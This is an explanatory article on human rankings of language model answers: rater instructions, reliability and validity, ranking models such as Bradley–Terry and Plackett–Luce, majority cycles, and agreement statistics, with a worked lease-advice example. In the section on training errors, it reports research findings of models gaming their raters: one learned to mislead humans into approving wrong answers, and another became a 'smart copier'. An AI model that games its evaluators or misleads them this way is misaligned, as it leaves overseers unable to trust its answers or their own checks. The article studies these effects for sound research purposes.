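# Human ranking of language model responses as a reference standard: agreement between raters and the cost of collecting rankings

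## What is being measured when people rank model answers?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, or prompt. To find out how good the replies are, researchers often show people two or more answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then use these choices as a reference standard, meaning the set of judgements that counts as correct when they train or check something else. They do this when nobody can write down the right answer in advance. Code can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but a person has to judge a cover letter, a news summary or advice about a landlord, because each can be good in many ways.

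### Why open-ended answers have no key

Older scoring methods counted the words a model's output shared with a text a person had written for the purpose; BLEU did this for translation and ROUGE for summaries. Word counts work tolerably only when all good outputs resemble one another. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) gives an example where good outputs differ. A model continuing a blog post titled "Recipes for success this Holiday season" might explain how to roast a turkey or how to cope with holiday travel. Both texts would be fine, but they would have little in common. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, turned to human comparisons partly because ROUGE scores had tracked human judgement poorly.

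Open-ended requests also make up much of what people ask of these systems. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors sort the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's models. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering, the tasks best suited to an answer key. Those figures are from before ChatGPT, but Alexander and Kling (2026) write in *Validity Without Ground Truth* that a growing share of people's questions, such as whether a ballot measure is worth its cost, has no answer key.

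An answer key can be missing for two reasons. A birthday poem has no right answer, so the reader's preference determines which response is better. Many legal or medical questions do have one, but finding it might take a specialist an hour, so raters use the preference of a quicker reader instead. Most of the problems with human rankings come from the second case.

### Two answers to a question about a lease

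Suppose a tenant with five months left on a lease has to move for work, and asks a model whether they can leave early and what it will cost. The model produces two answers. Answer A explains in four plain sentences that the cost depends on the state and on whether the contract has an early-exit clause, then asks the tenant for both details. Answer B has a bold heading, a bulleted list and a firm figure of one month's rent, with the section number of a statute. The statute is real, but it belongs to a neighbouring state. Under the tenant's contract, leaving early would cost three months' rent.

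The prompt and its two answers form an item. A person who judges the item is a rater (also called an "annotator" or "labeler"), and a rater who picks A or B has made a pairwise comparison. If there were four answers, the rater could instead order them from best to worst, which gives a full ranking. If five raters judge the item and four choose B, B is the majority label. When raters compare two models' answers to several hundred prompts, the share of comparisons that one model wins is its win rate. Researchers train a reward model on human comparisons so that it can score any new answer. A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to compare or score answers in place of a person.

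Answer B is a made-up example, but its fault is common. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) put 300 test questions about residential tenancy in New South Wales to several versions of one system, and two legal experts reviewed the responses. The simplest version reached the expected outcome on 82.3% of the questions, but only 58.7% of its responses also met the requirements on applicable law, supporting evidence and whether the system should have answered at all. Further safeguards raised the share meeting all these requirements to 82.3%, while accuracy rose only to 84.0%. The underlying model was small and dated from 2024, so these rates do not describe today's best systems. Even so, checking only the conclusion can miss most of the difference between a sound answer and one that is right by luck.

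Lay readers may well prefer the wrong kind of answer. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked people living in the UK how willing they would be to act on pieces of legal advice, some written by a lawyer and some by a language model. Participants who did not know the source were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice, and a second experiment gave the same result. Being written by a lawyer gave the advice no advantage with these readers, although the results do not show that the model's advice was worse.

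### Who decides what "better" means

The present practice took shape at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked raters to pick the best of four text continuations or summaries and trained a reward model on the choices. A year later Stiennon and colleagues did the same with pairs of summaries and supervised their raters much more closely. With InstructGPT, in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to the full range of customers' prompts and had raters rank four to nine answers at a time. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes the site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and can vote for one, for a tie or against both. The votes feed a public leaderboard. Model judges came into use at about the same time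 as Chatbot Arena, and in 2023 Zheng and colleagues used the site to study them systematically. According to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), they found that capable models could judge answers on a large scale but had systematic biases.

At each of these steps, someone had to decide what raters should look for. Stiennon and colleagues stated that their goal was summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments". They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the original post to someone who would read only the summary. They hired raters because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. The standard was the researchers' own opinion, which they passed on to raters through instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback.

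Ouyang and colleagues identified several other influences on the result, including the raters' own opinions, the researchers' instructions and the customers who supplied the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI picked those customers from a waitlist that it had seeded with its own employees. Because the raters had not written the prompts, they had to guess what the customer wanted. The instructions also changed. Raters put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In the lease example, a rater told to put helpfulness first has a reason to choose B, which at least names a sum, while the same rater told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first has a reason to check the statute and choose A.

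Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate the loose idea ("helpful"), an explicit definition of it, the instrument that applies the definition (instructions, buttons, a rule for combining votes) and the resulting measurements. A voting site that asks only which answer is better has no written definition, so each voter supplies their own. *Search Arena* (2025) accordingly treats a winning response as the one closer to the user's personal preferences, not as objectively correct.

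Researchers often call human ratings a gold standard. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) pointed out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that the usual practice of averaging ratings to rank systems rests on assumptions about raters that few people had examined. Translation researchers had met the problem years before. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), when their competitions began using human judges to choose a winner, critics found that the judges' pairwise comparisons often did not produce a consistent order.

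### Reliability and validity

Critics of inconsistent verdicts are complaining about reliability, which is whether repeated judgements agree, either between raters or for one rater on two occasions. Reliability is separate from validity, which *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) defines as the degree to which a measurement corresponds to what it is supposed to measure.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain how the two come apart with the example of a person's height. Write each measurement as the true height plus an error:

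ĥₙ = h + εₙ

Ruler measurements of a true height h are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the average of many approaches h. On dating sites, both men and women overstate their height, men by more. Each error is then εₙ = b + eₙ, where b is a shared bias and eₙ is an individual slip. Averaging removes the slips but leaves h + b, so more data makes the average steadier but no closer to h.

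Suppose all five raters choose Answer B, and choose it again a month later. Their rankings are perfectly reliable, and they are also a valid measure of which answer tenants like. But if the researcher wants to know which answer leaves the tenant correctly informed, all five raters are wrong, and a hundred more like them would make the same mistake. They share a bias, because each took a firm tone and a section number as signs of knowledge and none looked up the statute.

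There is experimental evidence for this bias. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer errors than the researchers did, and they missed more when the answer was assertive. In a related experiment, one group of raters gave overall quality scores while another marked specific faults. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it far less. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are imperfect, and the models are old. Outside the laboratory, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports two conversations in which the user picked the answer with the most mistakes, which shows that this happens but not how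 often.

Raters can also be consistent while judging a different quality from the one the researcher meant. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. A rater who always reads it as informative will give consistent answers each time the researcher repeats the question, so the researcher has to ask raters what they thought the word meant to find the misunderstanding.

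Low reliability limits validity, since a rater who picks at random measures nothing. More raters or clearer instructions can help when verdicts are scattered, but if raters agree while measuring the wrong quantity, the study needs a different question or different raters. The old data may still be useful for another purpose. For example, the five votes for Answer B are still decent evidence of what tenants find convincing.

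### What an error does in each of the three uses

Researchers use human rankings to train reward models, to compare models and to check model judges. The same mistaken preference causes a different problem in each use.

In training, the reward model starts from pairs in which a rater chose one answer over the other. Stiennon and colleagues adjusted the reward model so as to make this quantity small, on average over all pairs:

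−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the score that the reward model gives an answer, and σ is a function that turns the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so if raters choose B, training pushes B's score above A's regardless. The researchers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, so the model's target becomes whatever the raters liked.

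Ziegler and colleagues told their raters to penalise inaccurate and redundant summaries but said nothing about copying. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had become what they called a "smart copier". On news articles, it copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time, and raters preferred its output to human-written summaries in 84% of cases. The raters had some reason for this preference, because copying kept the summaries accurate, but the researchers had wanted something else. They suspected that some raters checked for copying because it was the fastest way to confirm accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues later traced InstructGPT's hedging on simple questions partly to their instruction that raters reward humility about what one knows.

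Training a model can also make raters worse at judging its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish what one wants (here, a correct answer), what raters with limited time approve, and what the reward model scores. They trained a model against a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and tested it on questions about long passages with known answers. Human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. The model was small, and raters had three minutes per question, a harsh limit but somewhat like the conditions under which people vote on a website.

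When researchers compare models, an error in the standard makes the ranking wrong without changing the models themselves. Random errors cancel out as votes accumulate, but a taste that voters share cancels out only if every model caters to it equally, and models differ a good deal in how they format their answers. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's voting site, and recalculated the ranking after adjusting for formatting, length and vocabulary. Of 116 models, 36 moved by ten places or more, and one fell by 48. They could not show that the adjusted ranking was a better guide to capability, since a well-laid-out answer may really be a better answer, and they recommend publishing both rankings. The standard can also drift: *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that voters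 have become more demanding over time. If the voters are the same people whose choices trained the model, the comparison will not reveal their blind spots. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out this danger in their own evaluation.

To check a model judge, researchers collect several human ratings per item, take the majority label and count how often the judge agrees with it. In the lease example, this method would penalise a judge for choosing Answer A after detecting that the other answer cited the wrong state's statute. It would reward a judge that favoured section numbers as the raters did, and that judge might then be used to grade millions of answers.

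Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that the method can mislead even when no rater has made a mistake. A rater who finds two verdicts equally reasonable usually has to pick one, and the majority label then hides that uncertainty. The researchers had five commercial models rate online comments for toxicity, then chose the best judge once by the usual method and once by a method that allowed for several acceptable ratings. The judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by the other. The same difficulty arises when raters must choose between two acceptable answers, although this experiment used ratings of single comments. Guerdan and colleagues say the problem also applies to leaderboards and to statistical methods that combine human and model ratings, because both start from the same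 kind of human verdict.

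## How do raters order answers, and how do their choices become a ranking?

Stiennon and colleagues documented their raters' work closely, so their project on summaries of Reddit posts is a good example of what a rater does.

### A labelling session

Before hiring a large team, the researchers compared many summaries themselves, had a few raters do the same, and talked through the disagreements. They then wrote instructions that listed the qualities to judge, starting with whether a summary captured the essence of the post, then whether it was clear and accurate, and then its purpose, conciseness and style. Earlier qualities counted for more, but raters had to learn the exact trade-offs through practice.

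New raters began with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they found out immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough, so training selected raters as well as teaching them.

In the main work, raters read the summaries before they saw the post and wrote what they thought each one meant. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who knows the post would miss. For example, one human-written summary in the data mentions a "First date after 3 years in a relationship". The post explains that the writer once had a girlfriend for three years but never went on a date with her. Someone who reads only the summary might think the couple are still together.

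The rater then read the post and marked a 9-point scale running from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. The researchers trained the reward model only on which summary won, and used the confidence ratings for quality control. For each rater, they found the confidence level above which they expected 80% agreement with the researchers' own choices, and they used only labels above that level when choosing between reward models. Training on confident labels alone did not help, because the less confident ones still carried some information. Finer scales may not improve a ranking either. In the simulations in *When Less Is More* (2025), rankings built from either-or choices approached the true order faster than those built from graded ones, especially when the judgements were noisy.

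Most comparisons went to a single rater, because the researchers wanted as many labels as possible. But 10–20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement, show raters where they differed, and dismiss the weakest raters. Most batches also repeated one kind of comparison, between an early model's summaries and human-written ones. Raters' preference between these two stayed roughly constant over time, which suggests that their standards did not drift.

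Studies that use the labels for testing often collect several per item instead. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three raters judge each of 400 pairs of replies in dementia-care conversations and took the majority label. Each wrong label matters more in a test set of that size than in the tens of thousands of pairs used to train a reward model, which can tolerate many errors. To limit the influence of raters' memory, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, showed the two orders of each pair to different raters and never gave a rater two pairs from the same question in a row.

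### Pairs, best of four, full rankings and scores

The simplest format is the pairwise comparison, where researchers have to decide whether raters may call a tie. If ties are forbidden, an evenly split vote could mean that every rater found the answers equally good and clicked at random, or that half firmly prefer one answer and half the other. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish such cases, even with better statistics. Researchers need more information, such as "neither" votes or repeat judgements from the same raters. Some designs offer two kinds of tie. On Arena, for example, one of them is a vote against both answers. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three raters judged 100 pairs with four labels, two of them ties, and every rater used all four.

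Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of four answers because, once a rater has read and understood a prompt, each further answer takes less work to judge. Each choice gives three pairwise comparisons, since the winner beats each of the other answers, but it leaves the order of the other three unknown.

Ouyang and colleagues collected more data for each prompt. Their raters scored each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all four to nine answers on a second screen. The interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the researchers dropped tied pairs when they trained the reward model.

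When a rater orders K answers, the order shows which answer the rater prefers in every pair. Each answer is paired with K − 1 others, but this counts each pair twice, so there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. With four answers, the formats compare as follows.

| Format | Answers the rater reads | Pairs the rater settles |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair separately | 12 | 6 |
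| Best of four | 4 | 3 |
| Full ranking | 4 | 6 |
| Separate scores | 4 | Up to 6, fewer if scores tie |

Ranking all K answers together saves more reading as K grows. Judging nine answers pair by pair means reading 72 answers, while a full ranking requires reading only nine. Feng and colleagues found that graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes per comparison when the answers came from models of differing ability, and 10.4 minutes when they all came from the same model. Six answers make 15 pairs, so comparing each pair once takes nearly two hours in the easier case and more than two and a half hours in the harder one. A full ranking probably doesn't reduce the time by as much as it reduces the number of answers to read, because the rater still has to go back and forth between them.

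The 36 pairs from one ranking also carry less information than 36 separate judgements. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A above C follows. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking without ties carries no more information than 19 yes-or-no answers. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. A rater who overlooks a false claim in one of the nine answers may get as many as eight pairs wrong. Because the pairs depend on each other, the reward model overfitted after a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. It fitted quirks of the training data and did worse on new examples. They solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step, which also let the reward model process each answer only once.

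In the remaining format, raters score each answer separately. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that raters struggled to make fine numerical distinctions consistently. People also use scales differently, so one rater's 3 may mean the same as another's 4. Averaging over many raters helps. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and the panel's average was highly reliable on all three. But few projects can afford twelve raters per item. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) instead corrected for strict and lenient raters statistically, by converting experts' scores into comparisons and estimating how each expert used the scale while working out the ranking.

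### Is comparing more consistent than scoring?

Researchers often choose comparisons over scores because they expect comparisons to be more consistent. The best test is to have the same people judge the same material both ways. Two experiments did this and reached different conclusions.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on five criteria such as composition and brush technique. Each expert scored the 50 paintings in one category from 1 to 5 and compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers measured how similar the experts' orderings were on a scale from 0 (no common order) to 1 (identical orders). Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and criterion. Each expert had made about twelve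 times as many comparisons as scores, which might explain the difference, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still had the advantage when they equalised the number of judgements.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of model answers, with two students assigned to each pair. The students scored the answers separately at one time and compared them at another. The two students agreed 59% of the time when comparing answers, and 54% of the time when the researchers derived the preferred answer from the scores. After correction for chance, agreement was nearly the same (0.40 against 0.38). The researchers found no evidence that comparisons were better.

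The experiments differ enough that both results could be right. The painting experts applied named criteria, and the analysis covered whole orderings, each built from hundreds of comparisons. The students judged "quality" without a definition, and the analysis covered individual pairs. The student experiment is closer to how researchers usually collect data on language models, so it gives good reason to doubt that a single comparison is much more reliable than a pair of scores.

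The two formats also often produce different labels. A student's comparison matched the preference implied by that student's scores only 60% of the time. The pairs that caused serious disagreement also mostly differed between formats. A researcher who switches format halfway through a project may therefore change what the labels measure, even if agreement stays the same.

Comparisons lack the fixed point that scores provide, so they cannot show whether the better of two answers is any good. Zhao and colleagues anchored the ranking from comparisons to the 1–5 scale by using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. With these anchors, two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by 0.157 points on average, and without them by 0.282.

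### From separate verdicts to one ranking

The usual way to combine pairwise comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score r and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

The competitors can be single answers or whole language models. The fitted scores are the ones that make the observed verdicts most probable. The formula given earlier for training a reward model does the same, except that a neural network computes the scores, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen.

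Rearranging the formula gives the difference in scores as the logarithm of the odds of winning. If model A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with model B, the difference is ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. Leaderboards often convert this to the Elo scale used in chess, where the difference is 400 × log₁₀(0.60/0.40), or about 70 points. Only the differences matter, because adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. The scores also predict the results of comparisons that raters never made. If B beats C 60% of the time, A should lead C by about 140 points and win about 69% of their comparisons.

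The basic formula doesn't account for ties, and how they are handled can change the result. Suppose A wins 45 comparisons, B wins 30, and 25 are ties. If the ties are dropped, A wins 60% of the remaining comparisons and leads by 70 Elo points. If each tie counts as half a win for both, A's share is 57.5% and its lead is about 53 points. Davidson's extension of the formula, which Zhao and colleagues used for their paintings, treats a tie as a third possible outcome with its own probability.

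For full rankings, the corresponding method is the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best answer, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, who call it simply the Luce model, give each answer a positive weight λ. The chance of choosing an answer at any stage is its weight divided by the total weight of the answers still available. For three answers:

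P(A, then B, then C) = λ(A) / (λ(A) + λ(B) + λ(C)) × λ(B) / (λ(B) + λ(C))

With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the order from highest to lowest weight has a probability of 3/6 × 2/3, or one in three, while the reverse order has a probability of one in fifteen. With only two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, where λ equals e^r. Ziegler and colleagues' best-of-four data cover only the first choice. The model treats a ranking of nine answers as eight successive choices, which avoids treating its 36 pairs as independent, but it assumes that removing an answer leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged.

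Splitting rankings into pairs also discards information about the raters. If half of them rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if raters are spread equally over all six possible orders. Someone who sees only the pooled pairs cannot tell whether the raters form two opposed camps or are spread over every order. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that researchers cannot identify the mixture of preferences in a group from pairwise data alone and need rankings of at least three answers.

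Kemeny–Young consensus combines full rankings without using probabilities. For every possible order, it counts the pairs that each rater ranked the other way round, then selects the order with the smallest total. Suppose three raters give the orders A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C. The consensus is A-B-C, which differs from the second rater's order on one pair and from the third's on another, for a total of two. The method gives only an order, so it doesn't show whether one answer leads another narrowly or widely.

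*Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (Ge, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this method to check model judges. Five raters from the research group each ranked the outputs of eight image models on 200 samples, and the researchers combined the rankings into a Kemeny–Young consensus. If every rater ranked every sample, the rankings contain 28,000 pairwise verdicts. Anole, the weakest model, differed significantly from all seven others, but only one of the 21 pairs among those seven differed significantly. The rankings therefore identified the worst model but left the order of most of the others uncertain.

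### When majority preferences form a cycle

All these methods produce a single order, but a group's preferences may not have one. Imagine a third answer to the tenant's question about leaving a lease early. Answer A is the careful one and Answer B is the confident one with the wrong statute. Answer C suggests finding a replacement tenant and talking to the landlord. Three raters rank them as follows:

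| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Majority votes can form a cycle even when each rater's preferences are consistent. Suppose raters 1 and 3 prefer answer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, so the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces the discovery of such cycles to the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull and their formal statement to Condorcet, after whom they are named.

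If each pair receives the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. It would produce the same scores for three raters who had no preference. Its predictions get worse if the researchers collect only A against B and B against C. The model then ranks A first and predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, although A would win only a third of the votes. Kemeny–Young does not produce a single ranking either, because three different orders tie with four contradictions each.

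Liu and colleagues prove that when no pair is exactly tied, a single score can match every majority preference only if there are no cycles. When they simulated random mixtures of the six possible orders of three answers, about 6% produced a cycle. If raters' rankings follow a Plackett–Luce model in which no answer is overwhelmingly better than the rest, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Real sets of answers often include some that are plainly bad, so this result may overstate how common cycles are in practice. A cycle among mediocre answers also does little harm if one answer beats them all, but under the same assumptions, such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows.

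There is less evidence from real raters, but in Feng and colleagues' study, disagreement between two people about the same pair was a much larger problem than cycles. Each question had six answers, which make 15 pairs, and two different people judged each pair. On the harder questions, an average of 6.5 of the 30 verdicts would have had to change to produce a consistent order. The two people disagreed on a third of the pairs, which accounts for about five of those changes and leaves about 1.5 for cycles and other inconsistencies. On the easier questions, such disagreements account for nearly all of the 2.2 changes needed.

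One person's preferences can also form a cycle, for instance if accuracy decides one comparison and tone decides the next. A full ranking hides the cycle because the rater has to put the answers in a consistent order, but separate comparisons can reveal it. Researchers who find cycles can use a model that predicts the result of each comparison directly instead of giving every answer a score. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), a model of this kind predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted them poorly. Researchers can also fit several orderings at once, one for each group of like-minded raters. In the lease example, this would recover all three raters' rankings.

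## How is agreement between raters calculated?

Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce and Kemeny–Young can all produce a ranking from badly split votes, so researchers usually report separately how much the raters agreed. They can calculate agreement in several ways, and in the example below, the same three rankings score anywhere from −0.13 to 0.78 depending on the method.

Suppose three raters each rank four answers to one prompt from best to worst. Rater 1 gives A, B, C, D, rater 2 gives A, C, B, D, and rater 3 gives B, A, C, D. Four answers form six pairs, and the table shows which answer each rater ranked higher in each pair. The left-hand column lists the two answers in an order in which they might have appeared on screen.

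| Shown (left, right) | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A | B |
| C, B | B | C | B |
| A, C | A | A | A |
| D, A | A | A | A |
| B, D | B | B | B |
| D, C | C | C | C |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Raters 1 and 2 agree on five of the six pairs, as do raters 1 and 3, while raters 2 and 3 agree on four. That makes 14 matches out of 18, or 78%.

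Some studies report how often all the raters agree, which is a stricter measure. Here it is four pairs out of six, or 67%. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs, but two experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which measure each one reports.

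### Correcting for chance

Two raters who click at random on two buttons will agree about half the time, so 78% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's κ, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two raters who judge the same items, rescales raw agreement so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the raw agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random, in the same proportions as their actual verdicts. In the table, rater 1 picks the left answer three times out of six and rater 2 picks it four times. By chance, both would pick left with probability 3/6 × 4/6 and right with probability 3/6 × 2/6. These add up to a P_e of 1/2, so κ = (5/6 − 1/2) / (1/2), or 0.67.

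When both verdicts are equally common, P_e is always 1/2. Writing a for raw agreement, the formula becomes:

κ = (a − 1/2) / (1/2) = 2a − 1

A raw agreement of 73% therefore gives a κ of about 0.46. Real studies with balanced verdicts report values close to the formula's. The research-report experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a κ of 0.428, exactly what the formula gives. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports that raters agreed on 72.1% of their picks, with a κ of 0.42, compared with 0.44 from the formula.

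Fleiss' κ extends the idea to more raters if every item has the same number of verdicts. For each item, it uses the share of rater pairs that agree. That share is 1 for the four unanimous items in the table and 1/3 for the two split ones, so the average is again 14/18. It calculates chance agreement, P_e, from all the verdicts pooled. Nine of the 18 verdicts are for the left answer, so P_e is 1/2 and κ is 0.56.

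Many projects can't meet the condition of equal numbers, because raters skip items or drop out. Krippendorff's α handles missing verdicts, and it works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, here 4/18. D_e is the chance that two verdicts drawn from the whole pool differ. After one of the 18 verdicts is drawn, nine of the remaining 17 are for the other side, so D_e is 9/17 and α is 0.58. This differs slightly from Fleiss' κ because the first verdict is not put back before the second is drawn, but the difference is negligible in large datasets. If rater 3 had skipped the last pair, α could still be calculated from the other 17 verdicts and would be 0.56.

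James (2026) writes in *Counting on Consensus* that α also suits ordered scales, because the researcher can choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. For example, a difference between 1 and 5 can count more than one between 4 and 5. But the deciding reason to use α is often that it allows for missing ratings. Of the 20 datasets of human judgements that Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) gathered in *ALTRA-TEST*, only four had the same people judge every item.

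### Agreement between full rankings

For two full rankings without ties, the usual measure is Kendall's τ. It takes the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order (n_c), subtracts the number they put in opposite orders (n_d), and divides by the number of pairs among n answers:

τ = (n_c − n_d) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Raters 1 and 2 agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so their τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Raters 1 and 3 also score 0.67, and raters 2 and 3 score 0.33, so the mean is 0.56. This matches Fleiss' κ because τ also equals 2a − 1, where a is the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree.

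τ treats every swap alike. Raters 1 and 2 disagree about which answer comes second, while raters 1 and 3 disagree about which is best, yet both pairs of raters score 0.67. A researcher who only wants to find the best answer should check agreement on first place separately.

Kendall's W covers any number of rankings at once. Add up the ranks that each answer received, and call the total t. If m raters rank n answers, then:

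W = 12 × Σ(t − mean of t)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Answer A has ranks 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4. The totals for B, C and D are 6, 8 and 12. The mean total is 7.5 and the squared differences from it sum to 35, so W = (12 × 35) / (9 × 60), or 0.78, which equals the raw agreement only by coincidence.

W is higher than the mean τ partly because its chance level is higher. Raters who rank at random have an average τ of 0 but an average W of 1/m, where m is the number of raters. Chance alone therefore gives an average W of 0.33 for three raters and 0.5 for two.

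If raters compare each pair separately instead of ranking all the responses, their choices may form cycles, and neither τ nor W applies directly. Kendall's coefficient of agreement, u, still works. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020) uses it for people comparing colours in augmented reality. The calculation divides the number of matching verdicts between raters on each pair (14 in the example) by the number possible (18), doubles the result and subtracts 1, which again gives 0.56. R Documentation's *kendall.u* states that each rater must judge each pair exactly once.

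| Data | Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, same items | Cohen's κ | 0.67 (raters 1 and 2) |
| Same number of raters for every item | Fleiss' κ | 0.56 |
| Some verdicts missing | Krippendorff's α | 0.58 |
| Two full rankings | Kendall's τ | 0.67 (raters 1 and 2) |
| Three or more full rankings | Kendall's W | 0.78 |
| Every rater compares every pair | Kendall's u | 0.56 |

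### What "moderate" agreement means

Papers often describe κ with a word, usually one taken from a 1977 article by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called a κ of 0.21–0.40 "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate", 0.61–0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", but gave no evidence for these boundaries. By this scale, the research-report experts' κ of 0.428 is moderate. When raters choose between two options and pick each about equally often, a moderate κ corresponds to raw agreement of about 70% to 80%.

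κ can move from one band to another when the number of possible verdicts changes, even if the raters' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two raters each give the right verdict 85% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other verdicts. Their κ is 0.49 (moderate) with two equally common verdicts and 0.66 (substantial) with five.

Other conventions set different boundaries. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an α of 0.571 for raters' grades on a 0–4 scale. Landis and Koch would call this moderate, but it falls below the level that Krippendorff treats as reliable. Omar and colleagues, who test whether a model can replace a human rater, set their minimum at 0.2 because even modest agreement shows that raters share some signal. Each threshold may be sensible for its purpose.

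Describing agreement with a label such as "moderate" also leaves out the uncertainty in the estimate. The κ of 0.421 in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* has a 95% confidence interval from 0.335 to 0.505, so agreement could have been fair or moderate. James recommends reporting such intervals and notes that researchers disagree on the thresholds between labels.

### When nearly all the verdicts are the same

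Chance-corrected measures can be low even when raters almost always agree, if one verdict is much more common than the other. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case, from a quality check of benchmark items rather than a ranking of answers. Two people checked 200 items; one accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but κ was exactly 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, given that the first person accepted everything.

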